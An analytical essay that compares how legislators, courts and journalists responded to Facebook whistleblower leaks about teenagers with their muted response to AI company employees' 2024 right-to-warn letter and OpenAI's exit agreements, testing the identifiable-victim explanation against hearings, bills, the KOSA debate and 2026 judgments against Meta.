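# Identified victims and future risk in the political response to platform leaks and AI insiders' warnings

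## What is being compared, and the explanation on offer

An insider disclosure is information or a warning that a current or former employee makes public about risks or harms at their company. Since 2021, disclosures from social media companies have mostly been platform leaks, in which an employee gives internal documents to journalists, regulators or legislators. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, leaked documents in 2021 that included the company's own research on teenagers who used Instagram. Insiders at AI companies have mostly issued warnings. The best-known early warning is the right-to-warn letter of 4 June 2024, in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let their staff speak about risks without retaliation. Haugen's documents concerned harm that had already happened, much of it to children, while the letter was mostly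 about possible future harm.

Legislators, courts and journalists responded strongly to the platform leaks, which led to hearings, bills and lawsuits, but their response to the AI warnings of 2024 and 2025 was muted. Commentators usually offer a psychological explanation. They say the public, and the politicians who answer to it, respond to a victim they can picture and an event they can remember, and a forecast offers neither. This explanation is attractive, but it is easy to state so loosely that no evidence could count against it. And in 2026 a warning with no identified victim did draw worldwide attention, so the muted response in 2024 and 2025 may not show how people treat forecasts in general.

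### Schelling's two deaths

The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. Writing in 1968 about the value of saving lives, he imagined a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, and predicted that "the post office will be swamped with nickels and dimes to save her." But if people read that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts would deteriorate and cause a barely perceptible rise in preventable deaths, he thought hardly anyone would shed a tear or write a cheque. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, give the real example of Jessica McClure, a toddler who spent 58 hours in a well in 1987 and whose family received more than $700,000 in donations. They reckon that similar resources spent on preventive care for children could save hundreds of lives.

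An identified victim is a particular, already determined person who suffers harm or will suffer it. A statistical victim is one of a number of people who have come to harm, or probably will, but whose identities are undetermined or unknown. The identifiable-victim effect is the claimed tendency to give more help to an identified victim than to statistical victims in equal need. The condition of equal need matters because political cases almost never meet it. Schelling's example does not meet it either, since the girl gains a few months and the hospital patients may be numerous, but he did not offer it as data.

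Jenni and Loewenstein list four other differences between the girl and the patients. Readers know things about her, so she is vivid. She will certainly die without the money, whereas each patient in Massachusetts faces only a small extra chance of dying. She is also the whole of the group at risk. Similarly, a crash that kills all 120 people aboard a plane kills everyone in the group, but a forecast of 120 air deaths in a year applies to the millions who fly. Finally, she is already ill when people decide whether to help her. Any of these differences could produce the reaction that Schelling described. Jenni and Loewenstein's own experiments pointed mainly to the share of the group at risk, which depends more on numbers than on who the victims are.

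Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tried to reduce identification to its minimum. They counted a victim as identified once somebody had settled who it was, even if the person asked to help never found out. Some of their donors read that a housing charity had already chosen which family to help, and others read that it soon would. Neither group learned which family it was.

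The victims whom legislators invoke tend to come with names, photographs and parents, and there is some evidence that the story matters more than the name. Reed, Hanzelin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The power of victim narrative*, using the American practice of naming bills after victims. In their first two experiments, people read a proposed law either with a victim's name and story or without them, and those who read the story were more likely to support the bill. Petrova (2026), in *The psychological power of naming legislation after victims*, gives the figures for a bill on drug and alcohol monitoring of people on parole. Among the 194 adults who read it, support was nearly 80 per cent with the story and about 60 per cent without it. A third experiment separated the name from the story, and the name alone made no significant difference on the main measures.

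Some of that gain may have had little to do with sympathy. The bill in the first experiment would have restricted solitary confinement for juveniles, but a few participants who read it without the story opposed it because they thought it promoted the practice. Nobody who read the story made that mistake. The participants were students and online volunteers, and their votes had no effect on any law. Even so, these experiments are closer to the political question than a request for a donation is, because the participants were judging a bill.

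### Who the victim is, and when the harm happens

Identification concerns who is harmed, while timing concerns whether the harm has already happened (realised harm) or may happen later (prospective risk). Combining these two distinctions gives four cases, all familiar from ordinary life.

| | Realised harm | Prospective risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Identified victim** | A cyclist who died under a lorry at a particular junction last month | A family whose house stands on the route of a road that the council plans to build |
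| **Statistical victims** | The extra deaths in a city during last summer's heatwave, which doctors can estimate but cannot pin on particular patients | The people who will die on the roads next year |

Identified victims of a future harm are rare, because people seldom know in advance whom a harm will strike. Jenni and Loewenstein give a good example from the debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement. Opponents could point to particular workers who would lose their jobs if the agreement went through, while supporters could offer only an expected number of new jobs. Congress approved the agreement in 1993 anyway. This was a single vote with many causes, but the opponents did not win it even though they could point to identified victims.

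Schelling's girl is hard to classify because she is already ill but has not died. By Jenni and Loewenstein's account, she belongs with the cases people judge after the event, because the decision follows whatever put her at risk. They also suggest that this difference between judging before and after the event is what remains of the identifiable-victim effect once vividness, certainty and the share of the group at risk are accounted for. After the event, they note, people ask who is to blame and find it hard to apply cost-benefit reasoning to someone already in danger. Small and Loewenstein instead place the core of the effect in whether the victim has already been determined. If timing is the cause, a leaked statistic about past harm should prompt nearly as strong a response as a named child, but it should not if determination is the cause.

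Insider disclosures do not fit neatly into the grid either. A leaked survey in which some share of teenagers report feeling worse about themselves belongs with the heatwave, because the harm has happened but outsiders cannot name anyone who suffered it. It moves up a row only when a particular child becomes part of the public story, often because a parent comes forward. Since a platform leak need not contain an identified victim, classifying every such leak as "identified" assumes the answer.

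Warnings about AI mostly concern victims who can't yet be identified, like next year's road deaths. The right-to-warn letter is a partial exception because it includes human extinction among the possible outcomes, which would put every reader and the whole population at risk. On the explanation that Jenni and Loewenstein's experiments favoured, such a warning might be expected to grip people more than one about a few thousand strangers. It may fail to because most readers think the probability is low. Jenni and Loewenstein describe a continuum with identified victims at the end where every member of the group is certain to die, and a small chance of death for everyone is far from that end.

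### How likely, as against how much people care

Availability, the other half of the common explanation, is judging how likely or frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman set out the idea in *Availability* (1973). They thought ease of recall was a useful clue, since common things are generally easier to recall, but that it misleads whenever something other than frequency makes an example easy to recall.

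People often confuse availability with the identifiable-victim effect. Availability affects how likely people think something is, while the identifiable-victim effect concerns how much they care. In an example from Tversky and Kahneman, a driver who passes an overturned car may feel for a while that accidents are more probable. The driver need not care any more about road victims. Similarly, a donor who sends money for a girl's operation need not think that her illness has become more common. Either effect could lead a legislator to act, though probably in different ways. Sympathy for someone already hurt is a reason to compensate and punish, while a belief that the harm will happen again is a reason to prevent it.

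Tversky and Kahneman thought that availability could also affect judgments about unprecedented events. They suggested that when an event seems so unusual that history is no guide, people try to construct a story that leads to it from the present, and judge the event likely if a plausible story comes easily. They expected many readers to have noticed that a film in which an accident starts a nuclear war makes such a war seem more likely for a while. This part of their paper is conjecture, whereas the ten studies before it used tasks with correct answers, such as counting words and recalling lists. But if the conjecture is right, an AI insider's warning can be highly available, provided the insider can tell a story that the audience finds easy to follow, and many films have already made such stories familiar.

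### Predictions that can fail

Combining the two ideas gives an ordering of disclosures by the response they should get:

1. Disclosures with identified victims get the most uptake.
2. Disclosures of realised harm without identified victims get some.
3. Warnings of prospective risk, with no identified victim, get little, even when the possible harm is far larger.

The first prediction fails if leaks with no named victim draw as strong a political response as leaks with one. The second fails if statistics about past harm draw no stronger a response than forecasts. The third fails if a forecast with no victim attached leads to hearings and legislation as quickly as a platform leak does. Finding a vivid detail afterwards in a warning that succeeded would not count in the explanation's favor, since almost any warning contains one. A fair test therefore classifies each disclosure by what the public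 knew on the day it came out.

A sharper test looks within a single issue. If identified victims matter, uptake should rise after the first named victim appears, while the technology, the companies and the lawmakers stay much the same. Comparing platform leaks with AI warnings holds none of those things constant. The industries also differ in age and number of users, and platform leaks usually come with internal documents, while warnings often do not. A gap in the predicted direction would therefore fit this explanation and several others.

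The ordering also leaves out the identified victim of a future harm. Small and Loewenstein's reasoning suggests that such a person should attract help, because the victim has already been determined. Jenni and Loewenstein's emphasis on judging after the event suggests a weaker response. Such cases are so rare that the record of insider disclosures is unlikely to show which prediction is right.

### Counting the response

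Uptake is what institutions do with a disclosure. Its measures are the time to the first hearing, bills introduced, floor votes, statutes, lawsuits and penalties, and news coverage, and they do not always move together.

A hearing is a meeting at which a legislative committee questions witnesses. It changes no one's legal duties, and committee chairs can arrange one quickly and with little political risk, so the time to the first hearing is a good measure of attention but a poor one of action. It is also slightly biased for this comparison, because committees like witnesses with a personal stake. A social scientist writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recalled testifying to the Senate on capital punishment alongside one other researcher and two women whose daughters had been murdered, and thought this mix was typical. That is one witness's impression, but if he is right,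 it is easier to build a hearing around an issue with bereaved parents, and some of the difference in hearings may come from how committees choose witnesses, regardless of what senators feel.

A bill is a proposed law that a single member of the United States Congress can introduce. Most bills go no further than the committee that receives them. If the committee sends a bill on, the full chamber may vote on it, and if it passes, the other chamber must pass the same text. The bill then becomes law if the president signs it or if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. The Senate can also pass a bill by unanimous consent, without a vote, if no senator objects. A bill that has not become law when the two-year Congress ends dies, and its sponsors have to start again. So a bill can have dozens of sponsors, emotional hearings and a lopsided vote in one chamber without placing any obligation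 on a company.

Only a statute creates a new duty, such as a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms. That duty may start years after the statute passes, or a court may block it first. Sympathy probably does more to produce hearings and new bills than statutes, because companies have time to lobby before a statute passes and legislators have to agree on its wording. An explanation based on victims could therefore account for hearings but not for statutes.

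Lawsuits and penalties need separate treatment because courts can order damages and regulators can fine companies under existing law, without waiting for a legislature. But a plaintiff generally has to show an injury, and a regulator has to show a breach. A warning about harm that has not happened provides little evidence of either. If AI insiders' warnings lead to fewer lawsuits than platform leaks, the difference would largely follow from these legal requirements and would be very weak evidence about psychology. For lawsuits and penalties, the fair comparison is between platform leaks and cases where an AI product has allegedly already injured someone.

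News coverage is the quickest of the measures and the least independent. Reporters cover hearings, and committee staff read the papers before scheduling them, so a burst of stories and a burst of hearings may be one reaction counted twice. Coverage also fades quickly, so a count of articles in the first week can make a disclosure look far more consequential than it proves to be by the end of the Congress.

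## What followed the platform leaks

### The documents and the first hearings

Frances Haugen copied thousands of internal documents before she left Facebook in 2021. The public first learned of them that September, when the *Wall Street Journal* began the Facebook Files, a series of articles based on the documents. One of the earliest covered the company's research on teenage girls and Instagram, which Facebook owns. Haugen identified herself as the source on 3 October, in an interview on the CBS television programme *60 Minutes*, and later that month a consortium of American news organisations published stories based on redacted copies. The documents stayed in the news for about six weeks, largely because Haugen and the editors released them in stages. The identity of the victims had little to do with it.

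The Senate held at least three hearings within about twelve weeks of the start of the series. On 30 September, a little over two weeks after the series began, Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, testified to the Commerce Committee's subcommittee on consumer protection. Haugen testified there on 5 October. The official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), lists 17 senators as present, although the subcommittee had 12 members. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified on 8 December.

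Senators had mostly percentages as evidence. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the subcommittee's senior Republican, quoted several from Facebook's own research. On Instagram, 66 per cent of teenage girls and 40 per cent of teenage boys experienced "negative social comparison". Of the girls who did, 52 per cent attributed it to images related to beauty. What Facebook called problematic use, and Blackburn called addiction, was most severe at age 14. These teenagers are statistical victims, and the figures are weaker evidence of harm than they sounded in the hearing. Negative comparison could mean a moment of envy or something that a doctor would treat, and teenagers' own reports of their feelings cannot establish what caused them.

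The senators tried to illustrate the numbers with individual examples. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, said that his staff had set up a fake Instagram account for a teenager interested in extreme dieting, and that Instagram had sent it more and more content glorifying eating disorders. He also said that parents had contacted him in recent weeks about eating disorders, bullying, self-injury and suicide, but he named none of them in his opening statement.

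Blumenthal's main comparison was with tobacco. As Connecticut's attorney general, he had sued the cigarette companies, and he remembered when the lawyers found files proving that the companies had known their product caused cancer and had hidden the research. He thought Haugen had produced the same kind of proof. This fits Jenni and Loewenstein's observation that people who judge a harm after the event ask who is to blame. A company's own research can show who is to blame without a named victim, provided the harm has already happened.

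By the end of that morning, much of the political response was already in place. Blumenthal and Edward Markey of Massachusetts had introduced a bill called the KIDS Act (not the KIDS Act of 2026), which would have banned addictive design aimed at children. Fifty-two attorneys general had signed a letter to the subcommittee, dated the day before the hearing. Blumenthal wanted the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. If uptake depended on identified victims, these steps should have come later, after the first families went public. They are better evidence for the second prediction, that realised harm without identified victims gets some response, though the response in those three weeks was larger than "some" suggests.

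Blackburn told the hearing that she expected that Congress, and that subcommittee, to lead the way on online privacy and on reform of Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. Despite the early enthusiasm, the Congress ended in January 2023 without passing legislation on either.

Haugen's documents also covered much more than teenagers. Blackburn spoke of human trafficking, forced labour and drug cartels on Facebook, and their victims are at least as badly off as a girl who feels worse about her looks. Yet the bills and state lawsuits that followed were mostly about children. So who the statistical victims are seems to matter a good deal, even when no one can name them.

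### When children with names entered the record

Selena Rodriguez, of Connecticut, died by suicide in 2021, aged 11. Her mother, Tammy Rodriguez, is now one of the best-known parents campaigning for a federal law, and Connecticut Public's *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety* tells her story. Selena had danced and run before the pandemic. During lockdown she spent far more time on devices, faced bullying, used filters to alter her face, and was hospitalized after she stopped eating. She had also lost an uncle who lived with the family and was almost a father to her. Her mother attributes the death to social media and what Selena encountered there. The family's federal case is still pending, so no court has ruled on that claim.

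Rodriguez says she made no connection with the design of the apps until after Selena died, when she saw a law firm's advertisement on Facebook. In January 2022, three months after Haugen testified, she sued Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, and Snap, which owns Snapchat. She was the first client of the Social Media Victims Law Center to file a lawsuit. Later that year she travelled to Washington to meet members of Congress. In January 2024 she was among the mothers who held up photographs of their children while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to senators. During the hearing he turned round and apologised to the families.

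In this case, the named child entered the record after the leak, the hearings and the first bill. Blumenthal had told Haugen that parents were holding Facebook accountable because of her bravery. Nobody has shown that Haugen's documents prompted Rodriguez's lawsuit, but they would plausibly help such a case. Bereaved parents often have no explanation of what happened, and their lawyers need evidence that the company knew of the danger. The documents offered some of both. If so, a leak about statistical victims helped to bring identified ones forward, and the usual account has cause and effect partly reversed.

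Arturo Béjar, the other main insider, is a more mixed case. He worked on safety at Facebook from 2009 to 2015, mostly on cyberbullying, and returned as a consultant to Instagram's wellbeing team from 2019 to 2021. NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reports that he returned partly because of how other users had treated his teenage daughter on Instagram. In 2023 he gave a long interview to the *Wall Street Journal* and told a Senate committee that Meta had pushed content to teenagers that promoted bullying, drug abuse, eating disorders and self-harm. Much of what he knew came from user surveys, as Haugen's material had, but from the first day his disclosure also included the experience of a particular child, his own daughter.

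A coalition of states sued Meta in federal court a few weeks before Béjar testified, and the hearing with the photographs came about three months after his testimony. No record separates the effect of his testimony from that of the lawsuit or of the parents' campaign, which by then was two years old.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in February 2022 and reintroduced it in the next Congress after it failed to pass. On 30 July 2024 the Senate passed it 91 to 3 as part of a larger package. The House never voted on the package, which lapsed at the end of that year's session, and the sponsors introduced the bill a third time in 2025.

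The 2024 vote is the best evidence in this record for the power of identified victims. It came six months after the mothers sat behind Zuckerberg with their photographs, and the companies and most of the senators were the same as in 2021. In experiments, too, people who read a victim's story were more willing to support a bill. But the 2024 bill was in its third year, and its sponsors, who came from both parties, had spent that time rewriting it to meet objections. Such bills sometimes pass without identified victims.

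On 29 June 2026 the House passed its own bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) gives the vote as 267 to 117. The party totals in Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* add up to 266 in favour (162 Republicans and 104 Democrats) and 117 against (32 Republicans and 85 Democrats). The extra vote in Roll Call's count may have come from a member of neither party. House leaders had brought the bill up under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, so it passed with only ten or eleven votes to spare.

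The House bill contains a version of KOSA without the duty of care, the part that the Senate sponsors and Tammy Rodriguez care about most. The Senate bill would require platforms to take reasonable care in designing and running their features to prevent or reduce listed harms to minors, including sexual exploitation, suicidal behaviour, eating disorders, substance use disorders, compulsive use, and some diagnosable anxiety and depressive disorders linked to compulsive use. Of these, eating disorders and depression are the closest to Haugen's documents. The House bill would instead require platforms to adopt and enforce "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against specified harms. Roll Call's examples are threats of violence, sexual exploitation and the sale of drugs and alcohol.

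Suppose an app keeps playing videos to a 14-year-old at two in the morning. Under the Senate bill, an enforcer could argue that the company failed to take reasonable care in designing autoplay, whatever its written policies said. Under the House bill, the argument would mostly be about whether the company had sensible policies and followed them, although the company would also have to offer controls that limit features that encourage compulsive use.

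Critics of the House version think this is too lenient on companies. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, argued that it would shield them just as they were having to defend themselves in court. Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who negotiated the final text, acknowledged that some parents wanted Congress to go further, but said the bill set a minimum and states could still pass stronger laws, including laws with a duty of care.

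Opponents of the Senate version object instead on free speech grounds. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, argues that a platform facing liability for a teenager's depression or eating disorder will take down lawful material to be safe, and that the government would in effect direct moderation. The American Civil Liberties Union opposes both bills on First Amendment grounds. Some LGBTQ+ advocates fear that platforms would cut young people off from material they need, and Markey, who voted for KOSA in committee, said afterwards that he shared the worry. Blumenthal answers that the bill regulates design and is neutral about content.

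Blumenthal's distinction between design and content holds up well for autoplay and infinite scroll. It is harder to defend for eating disorders, because part of the harm lies in what the teenager sees. A company that must reduce that harm has to decide which posts about dieting to recommend less, and it may also end up recommending fewer posts about recovery. When Blumenthal described his own test account in 2021, he was complaining about the content Instagram recommended. So the duty of care may be neutral in its wording and still change what people can find. Supporters can accept that effect and still think the duty is worthwhile. Britain made roughly that choice in its Online Safety Act of 2023, which put safety duties on platforms, but British courts have no First Amendment to apply.

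A second dispute is about age verification. Neither the Senate's KOSA nor the House's version requires platforms to verify users' ages, although the wider House package separately includes age checks for certain platforms that carry sexual material harmful to minors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that companies would verify ages under KOSA anyway to avoid liability, by collecting identity documents or scanning faces. It and other groups would prefer general privacy legislation. The companies are also divided. Snap, X and Microsoft support KOSA, while NetChoice, a trade association that represents Meta and Snap, has lobbied against both bills. Tammy Rodriguez is suing Snap, among other companies.

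Few of these objectors deny that children have been harmed, and some openly accept it. A victim's story, or a photograph like Selena's, may persuade a senator that something must be done, but it cannot settle the remaining argument, which is about what a law would do to everyone else's speech.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended KOSA by voice vote on 5 August 2026. *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) describes the vote as unanimous. On 30 September, hours before the Senate left for the midterm elections, Blumenthal asked for unanimous consent to pass the bill, but Paul's objection blocked the request. The bill's sponsors could still seek an ordinary vote, but that takes floor time, and the House would have to agree to the text.

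On 3 November, election day, 45 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to the leaders of Congress in support of the Senate version. Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open* reports their argument that a settlement with one company cannot protect children consistently across an industry. They were referring to the settlement their own offices had won from Meta that summer.

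### The states' case against Meta

The states had been involved since the letter of October 2021, and their case against Meta was ready for trial well before Congress had agreed on a bill. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey led it. They alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to hook young users, had lied to the public about the risks, and had broken existing consumer protection and children's privacy laws.

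The trial opened in Oakland, California, in August 2026, and Béjar was the states' key witness in its first week. He told the court that he had seen several internal studies of the risks to teenagers, and that the company had almost always chosen growth and revenue over safety. Zuckerberg had replied to Haugen's leak in 2021 with a post denying that Meta put profit ahead of safety, and Béjar said the post was not accurate. Meta denied the states' allegations, and its lawyer said that the company had taken the risks to teenagers seriously and had not deceived anyone about them.

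The two sides settled a week later, on 26 August. Deese (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*, reported a payment of up to $17.1 billion. According to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026), at least $12.1 billion is guaranteed over ten years. A further $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting equivalent safety features and each making a matching payment. These two amounts total $17.4 billion, and the discrepancy remains unexplained, so the guaranteed amount is the safer figure to use.

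Reports differ on how many states took part. Deese's figure of 29 also appears in Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, while News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) counts 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories. The smaller number probably covers only the states in the federal trial. An $18 billion figure also circulated, which News Anyway says reportedly includes a separate settlement with Texas. This would fit Schuettler (2026), *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, where New Mexico and Florida are the only states left out.

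Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers questioned the lawyers about the deal's terms and then approved it on the day the parties announced it, Law360 reports. In November, Biometric Update still described the deal as awaiting approval. That looks like a mistake, since News Anyway quotes her written reasons, in which she called it a "fair, reasonable, comprehensive, and good faith approach".

The terms go further in places than either bill in Congress. Teenagers will be limited to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, and the apps will lock between midnight and 6am unless a parent changes the setting. Meta must hide like counts by default, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, silence most notifications at night and in school hours, and let users turn off autoplay. An independent auditor will check whether the measures work. Most requirements last ten years, but the time limit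 and the night lock last only five unless other platforms sign on.

New Mexico filed its own child-safety lawsuit in December 2023. In March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had misled young users about the risks of its platforms and set a penalty of $375 million. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, explains how the jury reached that sum. The judge had told jurors to work out how many people under 18 in the state had used the platforms because they were not properly told of the risks, or would not have used them if they had been. The jury settled on 75,000 violations and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each.

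The 75,000 teenagers were a clear case of statistical victims, because nobody had to identify them individually. The judge then found that the state had a youth mental health crisis, relying on public health surveys, suicide rates and the testimony of clinicians and researchers. He noted, for instance, that persistent sadness or hopelessness among pupils in grades 9 to 12 was 16 per cent higher in 2023 than ten years earlier. He also used evidence from Béjar and from Meta's internal documents. According to one document, 26 per cent of the accounts Instagram had recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. In August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for teenagers' mental health and to change how its platforms work for minors in the state.

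Young people who sued individually have won much smaller sums. Geo News' *Meta settles with teen during trial* (2026) reports that a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 and awarded one young woman $6 million. The teenagers in the court's next two test cases either settled or dropped their claims. In October Meta settled with two more, publicly known only by their initials, who had told the court they started using YouTube as early as age three.

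### The New Mexico privacy order

On 21 October 2026 a New Mexico judge, Francis Mathew, ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion, the largest sum of all, in a case that was not about children. Hendricks (2026) explains in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that the order rests on 26 deceptive statements about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. They were made over more than 11 years, many of them by Zuckerberg or by Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer. The judge found that Facebook had continued to make these promises after its employees warned that it could not keep them.

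New Mexico's 2021 lawsuit grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The British political consultancy obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users through a third-party app and used it to target political advertising around the 2016 American election. Christopher Wylie, who had worked for the firm, made this public in 2018. He was an insider at the consultancy, not at Facebook, so his disclosure was not a platform leak in the sense that Haugen's was. After the scandal, Facebook promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but according to the order it notified users about two apps out of thousands.

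Jurors found 26 of 29 statements misleading and counted one violation for each Facebook user or state resident a statement reached, according to *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026). They counted 43,899,725 violations, which would have brought a penalty of nearly $219.5 billion at the legal maximum of $5,000 each. Mathew held that the maximum was justified but reduced the total to $25 billion, or about $570 a violation.

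Meta's main objection is that there are no victims. Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* reports that a Meta lawyer told the judge the jury had not found that any New Mexican had heard or seen the statements, or been harmed by them. The judge did find that apps tied to misuse had touched the data of at least 1.1 million New Mexicans, but few of those people could say what they had lost, and nobody held up their photographs in court.

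The four main outcomes, set side by side, run almost exactly against the idea that identified victims bring the largest response:

| Case | Whose harm was at issue | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles jury, March 2026 | One young woman | $6 million |
| New Mexico child-safety case, March and August 2026 | Teenagers in the state, whom the jury counted but did not name | $942 million |
| Multistate settlement, August 2026 | Minors in nearly every state | At least $12.1 billion, up to $17.1 billion |
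| New Mexico privacy case, October 2026 | The audience for 26 statements | $25 billion, before any appeal |

The table is not good evidence that juries prefer abstractions, because damages compensate one person for one injury, while a civil penalty multiplies a fixed sum by the number of violations, and a misleading statement to a whole state produces millions of them. The penalties per violation suggest the opposite. Jurors in the child-safety case imposed the full $5,000, almost nine times the $570 that survived in the privacy case. That comparison is imperfect, because the judge in the privacy case reduced the total rather than the rate, and a total of $219.5 billion would have been hard to defend on any facts.

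Willingness to go to trial also made a great difference. Hendricks reports that 46 states and two territories had settled their Cambridge Analytica claims against Meta for $459 million that summer. New Mexico refused to settle and won more than fifty times as much. Meta has said it will appeal, and Larson, Mekelburg and Fearn, in *Meta's $25 bn penalty marks a massive win*, quote its chief legal officer as confident of winning. The state may therefore collect far less, or nothing. Meta's lawyers had proposed a limit of $3.45 billion.

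The order is strong evidence against the version of the common explanation in which institutions act only when they can see a victim, since a jury and a judge acted here on broken promises, with hardly a victim in view. It is much weaker evidence against a narrower version, which concerns what moves legislators and the public, because a court applies laws that already exist. It also doesn't show that a forecast would have fared as well, because the statements were false when Facebook's executives made them, and the state could prove that with evidence about the past.

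Congress has done far less than the courts. By early November 2026, more than five years after Haugen testified, it had enacted neither KOSA nor the KIDS Act. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, but Haugen's documents concerned other harms. The Senate was due back on 9 November, and KOSA and the KIDS Act will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless enacted by then.

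## What followed the AI insiders' warnings of 2024 and 2025

### The right-to-warn letter

The letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared on 4 June 2024, eight weeks before the Senate passed KOSA. Eleven of its 13 signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Six people signed anonymously, including all four who then worked at OpenAI. The eminent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

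The signatories listed risks that ran from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over autonomous AI systems, which they thought could end in human extinction. They noted that AI companies, governments and other experts had already acknowledged these risks. They objected that AI companies knew a great deal about the dangers of their own systems but had only weak obligations to share that knowledge with governments, while confidentiality agreements kept employees from telling the public. Whistleblower law offered little help, because it mostly protected people who reported illegal acts, and no law yet covered many of these risks.

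They asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish critics by withholding money they have already earned.
2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. To let staff raise such concerns with the public as well, provided they protect trade secrets.
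4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that employees should use an anonymous channel first, once an adequate one existed.

They described no particular incident, product or injured person. The letter was a warning of future risk with no identified victim, and it came without internal documents. The newsletter Platformer headed its report with a reasonable question, *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The signatories would presumably have replied that their contracts prevented them from saying more.

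### The exit agreements

Those contracts had become public a few weeks earlier, in May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or even admit that the agreement existed. The blogger Simon Willison reproduced the main passage. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all the company equity they had already earned, which Piper thought was probably worth millions of dollars.

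OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so from people who declined to sign. According to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision for taking back equity but said he had not known about it. He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI. The company told current and former staff that it would not enforce the terms.

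Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had already refused to sign the agreement. He left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person across most tasks. *OpenAI Exodus*, a round-up of the departures, reports that his refusal meant giving up equity worth 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Altman's later assurance seems to cover him, so he may have kept the equity, but he expected to lose it when he refused.

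Kokotajlo makes the letter harder to classify. The danger he warned about had no identified victim, but he was himself an identified victim of the pressure already put on departing employees. Few people will feel much sympathy for a well-paid engineer over his shares, but legislators found the contracts much easier to act on than the risk of extinction, as their letters to OpenAI soon showed.

### Press coverage and letters from Congress

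News coverage came in bursts. The *New York Times* reported the letter the day it came out, and the technology press followed. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* included the full text. In July the *Washington Post* reported a former employee's description of rushed safety work before the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The *Post* was also the first to report that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. The stories ran for about two months, somewhat longer than coverage of the Facebook documents in 2021. A count of articles would be needed to tell whether they reached as many people.

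The complaint to the SEC was about the contracts. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter of 1 July supporting the complaint. The whistleblowers alleged, among other things, that OpenAI had required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up rewards that Congress intended for whistleblowers. Unlike the right-to-warn letter, the complaint gave the regulator a possible breach of an existing rule to investigate.

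Eight members of Congress wrote to OpenAI between 22 July and 8 August. Five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote first. According to The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions*, they were responding to press reports about departing safety researchers, a hack and employees' concerns. OpenAI answered on 31 July that it had set up an anonymous "integrity line" in March and had released all current and former staff from the ban on criticizing the company.

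Iowa Republican Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman the next day (Grassley, 2024). He began with the SEC complaint and said he was worried that the agreements might be stifling disclosures to regulators. He added that he had been raising the alarm about restrictive non-disclosure agreements for over a decade. He saw OpenAI as another example of a familiar abuse, and his objection did not depend on any opinion about AGI.

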